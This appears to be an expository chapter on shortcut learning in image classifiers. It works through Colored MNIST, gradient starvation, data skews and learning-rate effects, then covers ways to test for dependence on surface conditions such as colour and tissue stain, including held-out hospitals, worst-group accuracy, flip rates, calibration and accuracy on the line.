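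Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM on the coloured images. As a control, they also trained one on greyscale copies. *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reused the task, reports that the network trained on coloured images had three layers and used batches of 25,000 images, half of the training data.

| | Accuracy, training sets | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
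| Network trained on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained on coloured images did much worse than guessing on the test set, but it did not always follow colour. Suppose it gave the answer they both indicated whenever colour and shape agreed, and followed shape in a fraction $q$ of the cases where they disagreed. Its expected test accuracy would be $0.10 + 0.65q$, so its actual accuracy of 17.1% implies that $q$ was about 0.11. Its training accuracy was also slightly higher than any rule based only on colour and shape could reach, so it had probably memorised some individual images.

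The greyscale control shows that the digits were not too hard to read. Without colour, the network came within two points of the best score possible from shape alone. Its training accuracy was about 14 points lower than that of the network trained with colour, but its test accuracy was 56 points higher. A developer who compared the two on a random sample from the training conditions would have wrongly chosen the network trained with colour.

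Colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, which is a clue that it is unreliable. ERM pools the two sets, so it does not use this difference. The difference is the starting point for invariant risk minimisation, the training method the same paper proposes.

### Two routes to failure

In Colored MNIST, colour varied during training and was correlated with the label. A classifier can also fail on a new colour because colour never varied in training. For example, in tests on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, the hues change only after training.

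This second failure follows from the update formula in the stacking example, where each coefficient changes in proportion to its input. If a colour channel is always zero in the training images, its coefficients stay at their starting values, which are usually random. Those random values affect the answer when the classifier is later used on images where the channel is not zero. If the channel is constant but not zero during training, its coefficient has the same effect as a constant added to every score. In both cases, the network can depend on the channel without increasing its error on the training images.

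In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label, making nearly all of the 18,000 training pictures bluish and only about 20 greenish. A residual network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points on greenish test pictures. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

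The bluish pictures had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, and the greenish pictures had the reverse. If a linear classifier starts from zero and trains only on bluish pictures, its coefficients grow in the same proportions, 0.95 for blue to 0.05 for green. A bluish picture of a cat then produces evidence of strength $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. The same picture in green produces $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, about a tenth as much, because the classifier has hardly learned to use the green channel. Small errors elsewhere can outweigh such weak evidence.

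A surface condition that never varies isn't always harmful. In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line in the third colour channel of every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Brightening the line at test time, as a faulty camera might, lowered a network's accuracy by at least 27 points. When they erased the rest of the picture from that channel, leaving only the line, brightening it had no effect. It seems the network had relied on the picture in the third channel, and the brighter line interfered with it.

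They do not treat the tinted pets as a separate kind of failure. In their analysis, the difference between the blue and green channels looks like a copy of the picture in most training examples, so part of that difference predicts the label. This is a correlation of a sort, but the distinction still matters to a developer, because a table of colour against label would reveal a direct link between the two but not this subtler one.

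A classifier for tissue slides can fail in either way. If every training slide comes from one laboratory, the classifier has not been trained on any other stain. If one hospital supplies most of the tumours, its stain predicts the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem with a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. The detector could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could make reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia, but it did badly at new hospitals.

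The remedies differ accordingly:

- If colour never varied, examples in other colours can supply what was missing. A method that compares training conditions has nothing to work with, because the conditions all have the same colour.
- If colour is correlated with the label, more data from the same hospitals will contain the same correlation. The developer has to break it, for instance by recolouring images at random, or use a method that detects that it varies from one hospital to another.

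Removing colour works in both cases, provided the task doesn't need colour. The developer has to assume that hue is irrelevant, because training data that lacks a given colour cannot support that assumption.

### Four kinds of decision rule

Most photographs of cows have correct labels, so a rule based on the animal's shape could be right every time. Even so, networks use the grass. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn by the tests that they pass, using their stars and moons, where position predicted the class in training:

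| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | New images, other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training image | works | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

A shortcut is a rule, such as classifying by position, that only a changed test can reveal. Passing one changed test doesn't prove that a network has learned the intended rule. A network that counted white pixels would pass a test with new positions but fail once the objects' sizes varied.

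Colored MNIST does not quite fit this scheme, because the intended rule, shape, is less accurate than colour even under the training conditions. On new images from those conditions, the shape rule scores 75% and the colour rule 85%.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that classifiers learn shortcuts partly because they only have to separate the classes in their data, not model what makes something a cat. If texture is enough to separate cats from elephants, training does little to make the network use shape as well. A standard network labels a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Larger datasets don't necessarily fix this, because they have systematic biases too.

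The taxonomy defines shortcuts but does not explain why a network learns position when shape fits the training data equally well. This depends partly on the network's design. The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, with separate coefficients for every position, and a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut. Most designs do not prevent a network from using colour as a shortcut.

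### Simple features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones, even when both fit the data. A network can tell a red digit from a green one just by adding up the brightness in one channel, but to tell a 3 from an 8 it has to combine many pixels, none of which is much use on its own.

"Simple" can also mean that a rule needs only small coefficients. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a label that is a million times its true cause, and a misleading input that is about a million times the label. A model can predict the label from the cause with a coefficient of about a million, or from the misleading input with a coefficient of about a millionth. When a network has more adjustable numbers than training examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and common training procedures tend to find those with small coefficients.

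#### A proof for one model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training learns the shortcut first in a simple case. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them, as it does with the pixels of a digit. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, so the network can use it without combining it with other numbers. The remaining numbers are random.

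The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes each small adjustment using a random batch of examples. In the proof, training goes through these stages:

1. Very early on, the signs of the coefficients line up so that each neuron's response to the shortcut pushes the output towards the right label for most examples.
2. The coefficients for the shortcut and for XOR both grow at a rate proportional to their size. But the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so it quickly dominates.
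3. The network becomes confident about most examples. The shortcut coefficients keep growing, though more slowly, and learning of XOR nearly stops.

By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. By then, the network has processed enough examples that it could have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

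#### Gradient starvation

The third stage is an example of gradient starvation. As in the stacking example, the size of each update depends on the error $1-p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the correct label and starts at 0.5. If colour alone raises $p$ to 0.95 for most digits, the error on each of them falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Each then has a tenth of its original effect on the network, including on the parts that might have learned the shape.

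The full XOR proof covers only extreme correlations, where conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and more conflicting examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that XOR could recover and overtake the shortcut. Some neurons then specialised in XOR, but others kept the shortcut, so the network never lost it entirely.

They also worked out an idealised version with a single neuron. There the shortcut settles at a fixed level, and the XOR coefficient grows at the rate

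$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. At 1%, the network still eventually learns the intended rule, but more than four times as slowly as at 10%, and a developer might well stop training before it does.

### Skews in the training data

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks fail even on tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the shape always determines the label and can be detected with a linear rule, while colour is only partly predictive. They traced the failures to two kinds of imbalance, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

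#### The geometric skew

We start with a case where the classifier correctly learns the shape. Suppose shape is a single number equal to the label, 1 or −1, and colour is also 1 or −1 and matches the label in most examples. A linear classifier adds $w$ times the shape to $v$ times the colour. The maximum-margin classifier uses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. This requires $w + v \ge 1$ for the majority, where colour matches the label, and $w - v \ge 1$ for the minority, where it doesn't. The solution is $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, so the classifier ignores colour however strong the correlation is.

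Real shapes are not so uniform, since some digits are badly written. A larger group of examples is likelier to contain hard ones, and Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that fitting more images takes larger coefficients. Suppose the hardest example in the majority has a shape value of only 0.1, while the hardest in the much smaller minority has 0.5. A classifier that used shape alone would need $w = 10$. If it also uses colour, the requirements are

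$$0.1w + v \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5w - v \ge 1,$$

and the smallest solution is $w \approx 3.33$ and $v \approx 0.67$. The sum of squares falls from 100 to about 11.6. Colour helps with the hard majority examples, and the minority examples are easy enough that the shape can overrule it. But now change the colour of the hardest majority example. Its score becomes $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$, and the classifier gets it wrong.

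Their theorem puts bounds on this effect. Let $r$ be the size of the coefficients needed to fit the minority by shape alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. Leaving out some small terms, the colour coefficient satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

Reversing the colour lowers an example's score by $2v$. If $r$ is 0.04, then $v$ is at least 0.6, and an example with a score of 1 drops to −0.2 or lower. If $r$ is 0.8, then $v$ is at most 0.25, and the same example keeps a score of at least 0.5. The classifier therefore withstands the reversal better when the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset.

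Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines through pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In half of the training images the line pattern matched the class, and in the rest it was one of the other nine patterns. A residual network scored 84.6% under the training conditions and 72.5% when the lines no longer correlated with the class. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the network did not recognise every object, even with correct labels. The lines may therefore have given it information that it could not get from the rest of the picture.

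#### The statistical skew

In the easy case, shape equals the label and the maximum-margin classifier ignores colour. Gradient descent converges to that classifier only as training time goes to infinity. Let $p$ now be the share of examples in which colour agrees with the label. At the start, the average example raises the colour coefficient by an amount proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.8 if $p$ is 0.9. Later steps would reduce colour's influence relative to shape, but only slowly, because the steps shrink as the errors do.

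For an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logarithmic one, the coefficients after training time $t$ have an exact formula:

$$w + v = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w - v = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the ratio of $v$ to $w$ is 0.70 at $t = 1$, 0.26 at $t = 100$, 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. In this small example, shape always outweighs colour, so every answer is right. But the remaining coefficient on colour can cause errors if the colour becomes more intense or the shape harder to read.

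To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digits, one with a colour signal that agreed with the label and one with a signal that did not. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder examples, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. But a network trained with the duplicates depended more on the added signal, and so did a residual network in a similar test on CIFAR-10.

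The researchers proved that linear classifiers on these easy tasks don't rely on colour when neither skew is present. But the residual network was still somewhat sensitive to the lines when trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 data, which has neither skew. The researchers suspect this is related to how neural networks learn. The XOR model also leaves unclear how much simplicity contributes, because its shortcut is simpler than the intended rule and also holds for a large majority of examples.

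Repeating the few conflicting examples during training corrects the statistical skew. The geometric skew remains because the repeats do not make those examples any harder to fit, so new conflicting examples would help more.

### Where a shortcut sits in the network

If a shortcut occupied one layer, developers could retrain that layer and keep the rest. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way, using four types of image network, each divided into six blocks of layers. One shortcut was a faint handwritten digit that nearly always matched the class and appeared in the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The others were the backgrounds of bird photographs and the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA.

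Researchers trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with the shortcut. The two networks shared some blocks, which learned from only one kind of image, and their remaining blocks learned separately. The researchers varied which blocks were shared to measure how much each part of the network added to the error on clean images.

Multiple blocks contributed to the damage. The early layers did so mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the deeper layers mostly by losing features that would have worked on clean images. The pattern of encoding depended heavily on the dataset and the type of network. In networks already trained on other images, these two factors together explained 87% of its variation. A repair that works for one hospital's slides and one network may therefore not work for another hospital's slides or another network.

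The loss of useful features in deep layers is a problem for one popular fix, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. This works only if the shape information still reaches that layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar treat the separate groups of neurons in their simulations as support for this fix, but those networks had only two layers, so a feature could not be lost partway through.

### Learning rate and batch size

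The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a network's weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks of several designs at increasing rates until training broke down. Larger rates consistently reduced the networks' dependence on shortcuts. The datasets included CelebA and a version of Colored MNIST in which shape always gives the right label and colour conflicts with that label in 2.5% of the training images.

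Their explanation, like gradient starvation, begins with the network learning colour first, which it does at any learning rate. With a high learning rate, its scores also grow quickly, so it becomes very confident whether colour is right or wrong. Suppose colour contributes a score of size $z$ towards the label it suggests. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ on an image where colour is right and $\ln(1+e^{z})$ on one where it is wrong. With 39 images of the first kind for every one of the second, the second kind makes up about 10% of the total loss when $z$ is 1 and 95% when $z$ is 5.

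Growing confidence therefore has two opposite effects on whether the network learns the shape. Most examples stop contributing to learning, which leaves little training signal for the shape, but the few that contradict the colour come to dominate the signal that remains. Which effect is stronger depends on how many conflicting examples there are and on what the network does with them. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network trained in small steps can keep its shortcut and memorise the exceptions one by one. They admit that this is far from a complete explanation.

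Studies disagree more directly about batch size. In Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network trained on a two-class Colored MNIST learned the colour quickly and only later relied mainly on the digit. Smaller batches reduced its bias towards colour. According to the paper's theory, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the intended feature. But LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that training on random batches can end in complete reliance on the shortcut.

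The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because they rest on different assumptions. The XOR proof applies to training with batches large enough that each step has little randomness, which is close to training on the whole dataset at once. It also assumes that there are almost no conflicting examples. Li and colleagues assume that the network has separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature, an assumption the XOR proof does not make.

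In the original Colored MNIST, predicting from shape gets a quarter of the recorded labels wrong, while predicting from colour gets only 15% wrong. A network that switched from colour to shape would therefore raise its training error. Smaller batches or larger steps would not change which rule fits the labels best.

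## Testing whether a classifier depends on a surface condition

A network that relies on colour is about 85% accurate on new images from the Colored MNIST training conditions, so an ordinary test will not reveal this reliance. To find such a dependence, a developer can hold out whole conditions for testing, report accuracy for each combination of class and condition, test the same inputs with their surface condition changed, and check the values of the classifier's scores as well as their order.

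### Holding out whole conditions

A random split puts slides from every hospital in both the training and test sets. A developer with slides from five hospitals can instead train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this with each hospital in turn. The same method works for cameras or seasons. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses several datasets split this way. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the training and test photographs come from different cameras. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018.

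A random split can hide large differences in how well models work on data from a new source. On Camelyon17, a set of small images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate on new images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

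Developers use a validation set of labelled data to choose between models and settings. This set often contains the same misleading correlation as the training data, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A classifier that relies on the shortcut then performs well at every stage until it is in use. With data from enough hospitals, a developer can hold out one hospital's data for choosing settings and another's for the final test.

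A held-out condition exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well there. Suppose a developer trains on the Colored MNIST set where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and holds out the one where it does so 80% of the time. On the held-out set, the colour rule still beats the shape rule, 80% to 75%. The only warning is that the colour rule's accuracy drops ten points between the two sets while the shape rule's stays the same.

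Even when accuracy falls at a new hospital, the developer cannot tell why from the split, because the stain, the scanner and the patients all change together.

### Accuracy for each class and condition

The next step is to break the results down. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives a formula for worst-group accuracy that covers several surface conditions at once:

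$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Each group $g$ is one combination of a class with a value for every surface condition, $D_g$ is the set of $n_g$ test examples in that group, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In UrbanCars, a collection of artificially composed pictures, the classifier must tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each be urban or rural, so there are eight groups. A dataset with two diagnoses, five hospitals and three scanners would have 30 groups.

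With so many groups, some will be small. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is 80%, a test on 500 examples gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, but a test on 20 gives about 18. Taking the minimum across groups adds to the error. If all 30 groups had a true accuracy of 80% and 20 examples each, the lowest score would average about 60% by chance alone. A developer should therefore report the group sizes next to the accuracies.

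When Delzer and Bender made data scarce and the misleading correlation very strong, as it might be in medicine, the validation set had too few examples of the rare combinations for them to choose reliably between models. Datasets also rarely record the surface condition, and adding this information by hand is often infeasible.

### Changing only the surface condition

In a paired test, the developer makes a second version of each input that differs only in its surface condition, then compares the two predictions. Because the tissue or the object is the same, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result. A simple measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the predicted label changes:

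$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f(t(x_i))]$$

Here $t$ is the transformation, such as swapping red and green. The flip rate needs no labels, and it can detect changes that leave accuracy the same. If recolouring corrects 10% of a classifier's answers and makes another 10% wrong, its accuracy doesn't change.

Swapping the colours in Colored MNIST flips 100% of the colour rule's predictions and 0% of the shape rule's. The trained network's test accuracy implied that it followed shape in about 11% of the cases where the cues conflicted. Every digit has one version in which the cues agree and one in which they conflict, so on the same assumptions the network's flip rate would be about 89%.

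#### Hue rotation in nine networks

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran a paired test on photographs. They trained nine networks of the same design, ResNet-34, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then rotated the hue of every test picture around the colour wheel in steps of 36 degrees, which gives ten versions including the original. They published averages for six of the networks:

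| Training | Original photographs | Average over ten hues | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| With random noise added | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| With repainted photographs added | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| On images altered to fool the network | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |
| Partly from an event-camera network | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Only from an event-camera network | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |

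An event camera records changes in brightness but not colour. The last two networks learned partly or wholly by imitating the outputs of a network trained on such recordings. Of the other three, the one that imitated a network trained on ordinary pictures was about as sensitive to hue as the standard network. The two that imitated networks trained on greyscale or black-and-white pictures were less sensitive.

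The average includes the unrotated pictures. Without them, the standard network's accuracy is about 60.5%, a drop of 13 points. Its accuracy fell especially sharply at certain angles, so testing only one or two colours could miss the problem.

A flat accuracy curve is not enough to recommend a model. The network that learned only from the event-camera network lost about one point of accuracy when the colours were wrong, but the standard network was still more accurate on average with those colours.

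Networks that favoured shape over texture were not always stable under colour changes either. Kihara and colleagues tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects. The network trained on altered images and the one trained on repainted images both chose the shape far more often than the standard network did. Yet under hue rotation, the network trained on altered images lost the most accuracy, and the one trained on repainted images did little better than the standard network. A developer who cares about colour therefore has to test it directly.

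Hue is partly a surface condition in ImageNet, but it also helps identify some classes. A lemon that turns green looks more like a lime, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect useful knowledge about colour. Each network was trained only once, so the small differences in the table are hard to interpret.

#### A staining protocol

To run a paired test on tissue, Schoenpflug and colleagues simulated different stains on digital slides. Their protocol has three steps:

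1. **Choose reference stains.** They measured the colour and intensity of both dyes in Ochi and colleagues' images, which cover 13 stainings and seven scanners. This gave a library of 91 combinations. Leaving out two stainings with unrealistically dark haematoxylin, they picked four references: the palest stain, the darkest, the one whose two dyes were closest in colour, and the one whose dyes were furthest apart.
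2. **Measure the test slides.** They sampled ten small regions from each slide and recorded the same properties, separating the dyes by how much light each absorbs.
3. **Recolour the slides and run the models.** In two of the simulated conditions they changed only the intensity, and in the other two only the colours of the dyes. The tissue structure stayed the same.

The simulated stains were mostly within the range of real ones. Haematoxylin intensity in the test slides ran from 0.57 to 3.10, compared with 0.68 and 3.22 for the pale and dark references. The angle between the two dyes' colours, which measures how much they differ, ran from 5.1 to 23.6 degrees in the test slides, compared with 5.0 and 15.9 for the references. The protocol therefore did not test the largest colour differences found in real slides.

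Schoenpflug et al. trained 300 models to detect microsatellite instability, a genetic sign of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer slides from 591 patients. Each used one of three foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The 300 models differed in their random starting values, their training settings and the hospitals left out of training. The researchers tested these and six published models, 306 in total, on 738 patients from a separate collection.

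With the original stain, the models' AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Across the five conditions (the original stain and the four simulations), the difference between a model's highest and lowest AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

| Stain | Models that did best with it | Median change in AUC | Largest drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | – | – |
| Pale | 30 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Dark | 127 | +0.001 | 0.044 |
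| Dyes distinct in colour | 51 | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| Dyes similar in colour | 33 | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The typical model's performance hardly changed, but some models' performance fell a lot, and no stain was best for all models. More accurate models tended to have slightly smaller ranges. The correlation is −0.22 in the paper's abstract and −0.28 in its results section, but with either figure, a model's AUC accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in its stability. The correlation was stronger among models built on the foundation model UNI2-h (−0.51) and not statistically significant among those built on another, H-Optimus-1 (−0.14).

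#### Choosing between two models

Suppose model A has an AUC of 0.91 and a range of 0.06, and model B has an AUC of 0.89 and a range of 0.01. A's AUC could fall to 0.85 with an unfavourable stain, while B's could not fall below 0.88. A hospital that always uses the stain on which A scored 0.91 might still prefer A, but one that receives slides from many laboratories has reason to choose B.

Ten of the 306 models had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Among them, a published model from 2023 and the best UNI2-h model both had an AUC of about 0.911, with wide, largely overlapping confidence intervals, so AUC was no basis for choosing between them. The published model's range was 0.021, while the seven UNI2-h models had ranges of 0.009 to 0.013.

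However, the range includes improvements as well as losses. The published model rose to 0.920 with dark staining, so its lowest AUC must have been about 0.90. A UNI2-h model that started at 0.911 could have fallen to nearly the same level. For a hospital, the lowest AUC among the stains it expects is therefore more useful than the range.

The protocol also does not simulate blur, air bubbles or folded tissue, and it does not model blood or dead tissue accurately. Each simulation gives every slide the same target intensity or the same dye colours, which removes some of the natural variation between slides. This reduced variation may be part of the reason dark staining helped so many models.

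### Checking the scores as well as the ranking

A paler stain that halves every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but the AUC can fall when a hospital pools slides with different stains. Suppose one laboratory's tumour slide scores 0.6 and its healthy slide 0.4, while a second laboratory's paler slides score 0.3 and 0.2. The AUC is 1 within each laboratory but 0.75 in the pooled set, because the paler tumour slide scores below the darker healthy one. A test that gives all slides the same stain cannot detect this drop.

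Calibration is the match between a classifier's scores and how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 slides a tumour probability of 0.9, about 90 of them contain a tumour. To check this, a developer sorts the slides into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of positive cases:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share positive}_b\bigr|$$

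Suppose a new hospital has 200 slides that score about 0.9, of which only 60% contain a tumour, and 300 slides that score about 0.1, of which 10% do. The calibration error is $0.4\times0.3 + 0.6\times0 = 0.12$. All of it comes from the high scores, which doctors are most likely to act on.

Calibration has to be checked separately for each condition, because overconfidence at one hospital can cancel underconfidence at another in pooled results. This requires labels from each condition. Schoenpflug and colleagues left this check to future work.

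### Accuracy on the line

The best model under the source conditions is often also the best under new conditions, and when it is, testing under new conditions matters less. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's accuracy under source conditions against its accuracy under target conditions. For many datasets the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Models were usually less accurate under target conditions, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

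The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in target accuracy among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later collection of similar pictures. It accounted for 98.4% when models were tested on satellite images from later years, but only 53.6% for wildlife networks trained from scratch and tested on images from new cameras.

The line is straightest after a rescaling with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple model in which each class is a round cloud of points. In the target data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor $\alpha$, the spread of each cloud changes by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

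$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, source accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% become target accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%. The random shift has little effect because, when the input has many dimensions, the shift is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses.

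#### When the line breaks

That last step assumes that the shift has nothing to do with what the classifier learned. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST violates this assumption because it changes the feature the network relies on. A network that follows shape in a fraction $q$ of the conflicting cases has an accuracy of $0.85 - 0.10q$ under the training conditions and, as before, $0.10 + 0.65q$ on the test set. For each point of accuracy lost under the training conditions, test accuracy rises by 6.5 points, so the line slopes downwards. A developer who chose the model with the highest accuracy under the training conditions would therefore get the one with the lowest accuracy on the test set.

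Mislabelled training examples can also turn the correlation between source and target accuracy from positive to negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation was positive for models trained on another version of Colored MNIST with few wrong labels, but negative when many labels were wrong. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels.

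Some exceptions have a weak linear trend or none, rather than a downward slope. Camelyon17 showed no clear line. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports downward slopes in several real datasets, so the reversal is not confined to artificial ones.

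#### Are the benchmarks badly specified?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the upward slopes result from faults in the benchmarks, whereas many researchers had taken them to mean that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. A benchmark can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the target data. They derived conditions for this and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had accuracy on the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts.

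Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a detector for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the test X-rays from a new hospital also show the tubes, a detector that relies on the tubes will do well on the test but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

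The argument depends on the benchmark's purpose. If a developer wants to know how well a model will classify next year's satellite images, a dataset of later images is a fair test whether or not it has an upward slope. It is a poor test if researchers use it to conclude that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts.

An upward slope across all the target data can also hide a downward slope on part of it. Suppose an improved model's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on three-fifths of the target data but falls from 60% to 50% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises from 66% to 74%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, OODSelect found subsets, some containing more than half of the target data, on which models with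 higher source accuracy were less accurate.

A search through many possible subsets might just collect difficult or mislabelled examples. To reduce this risk, the researchers set aside the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They also report that the images in each subset share recognisable content, which would be unlikely if the search had only picked up noise.

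### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that installs a classifier may have thousands of its own slides but no labels for them. The simplest way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data is to average the probability the classifier gives its chosen label. This works if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, but classifiers tend to become overconfident when conditions change.

The ideal network for Colored MNIST is about 94% confident when colour and shape agree and 65% confident when they conflict. It is well calibrated under the training conditions, where its average confidence and its accuracy are both 85%. In the test set, where colour and shape agree for 30% of the images, its average confidence is about 74%, but its accuracy is 10%.

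Other methods compare the answers of several networks. They rely on networks rarely agreeing on a wrong answer, which does not hold when the networks have learned the same shortcut. For example, two networks that classify digits by colour agree on every digit in the test set and misclassify 90% of them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimate a classifier's accuracy with the help of CLIP, a separate foundation model trained on pictures and their captions. Their method rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's typical confidence and blends the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It then estimates accuracy from how closely the classifier's predictions match the blend.

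Across a range of image datasets, the estimate was off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. The improvement is small, and an error of about 6.5 points could hide a serious loss of accuracy. The method also assumes a covariate shift, so it would miss a concept shift.

### Conditions nobody thought to vary

A paired test covers only the changes that somebody thought to make. A tissue classifier could pass every test of stain and still depend on pen marks or on how the scanner compresses its files. Testing on data from a hospital left out of training can catch such a dependence even if nobody suspected it, but only if that hospital's data differ from the training data in that respect.

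Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can sometimes find a shortcut that nobody suspected. For each image, it makes a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classifier's answer, then groups similar heatmaps. One known shortcut of this kind was a copyright tag in the corner of photographs, which a classifier used to recognise horses. But when Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups, it struggled with complex features and very rare combinations. It is also likely to be less useful for stain than for a tag, because stain affects the whole image and a heatmap shows only where the important pixels are. A person still has to look at each group of images and work out what they have in common.

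## Preprocessing the input and building colour into the network

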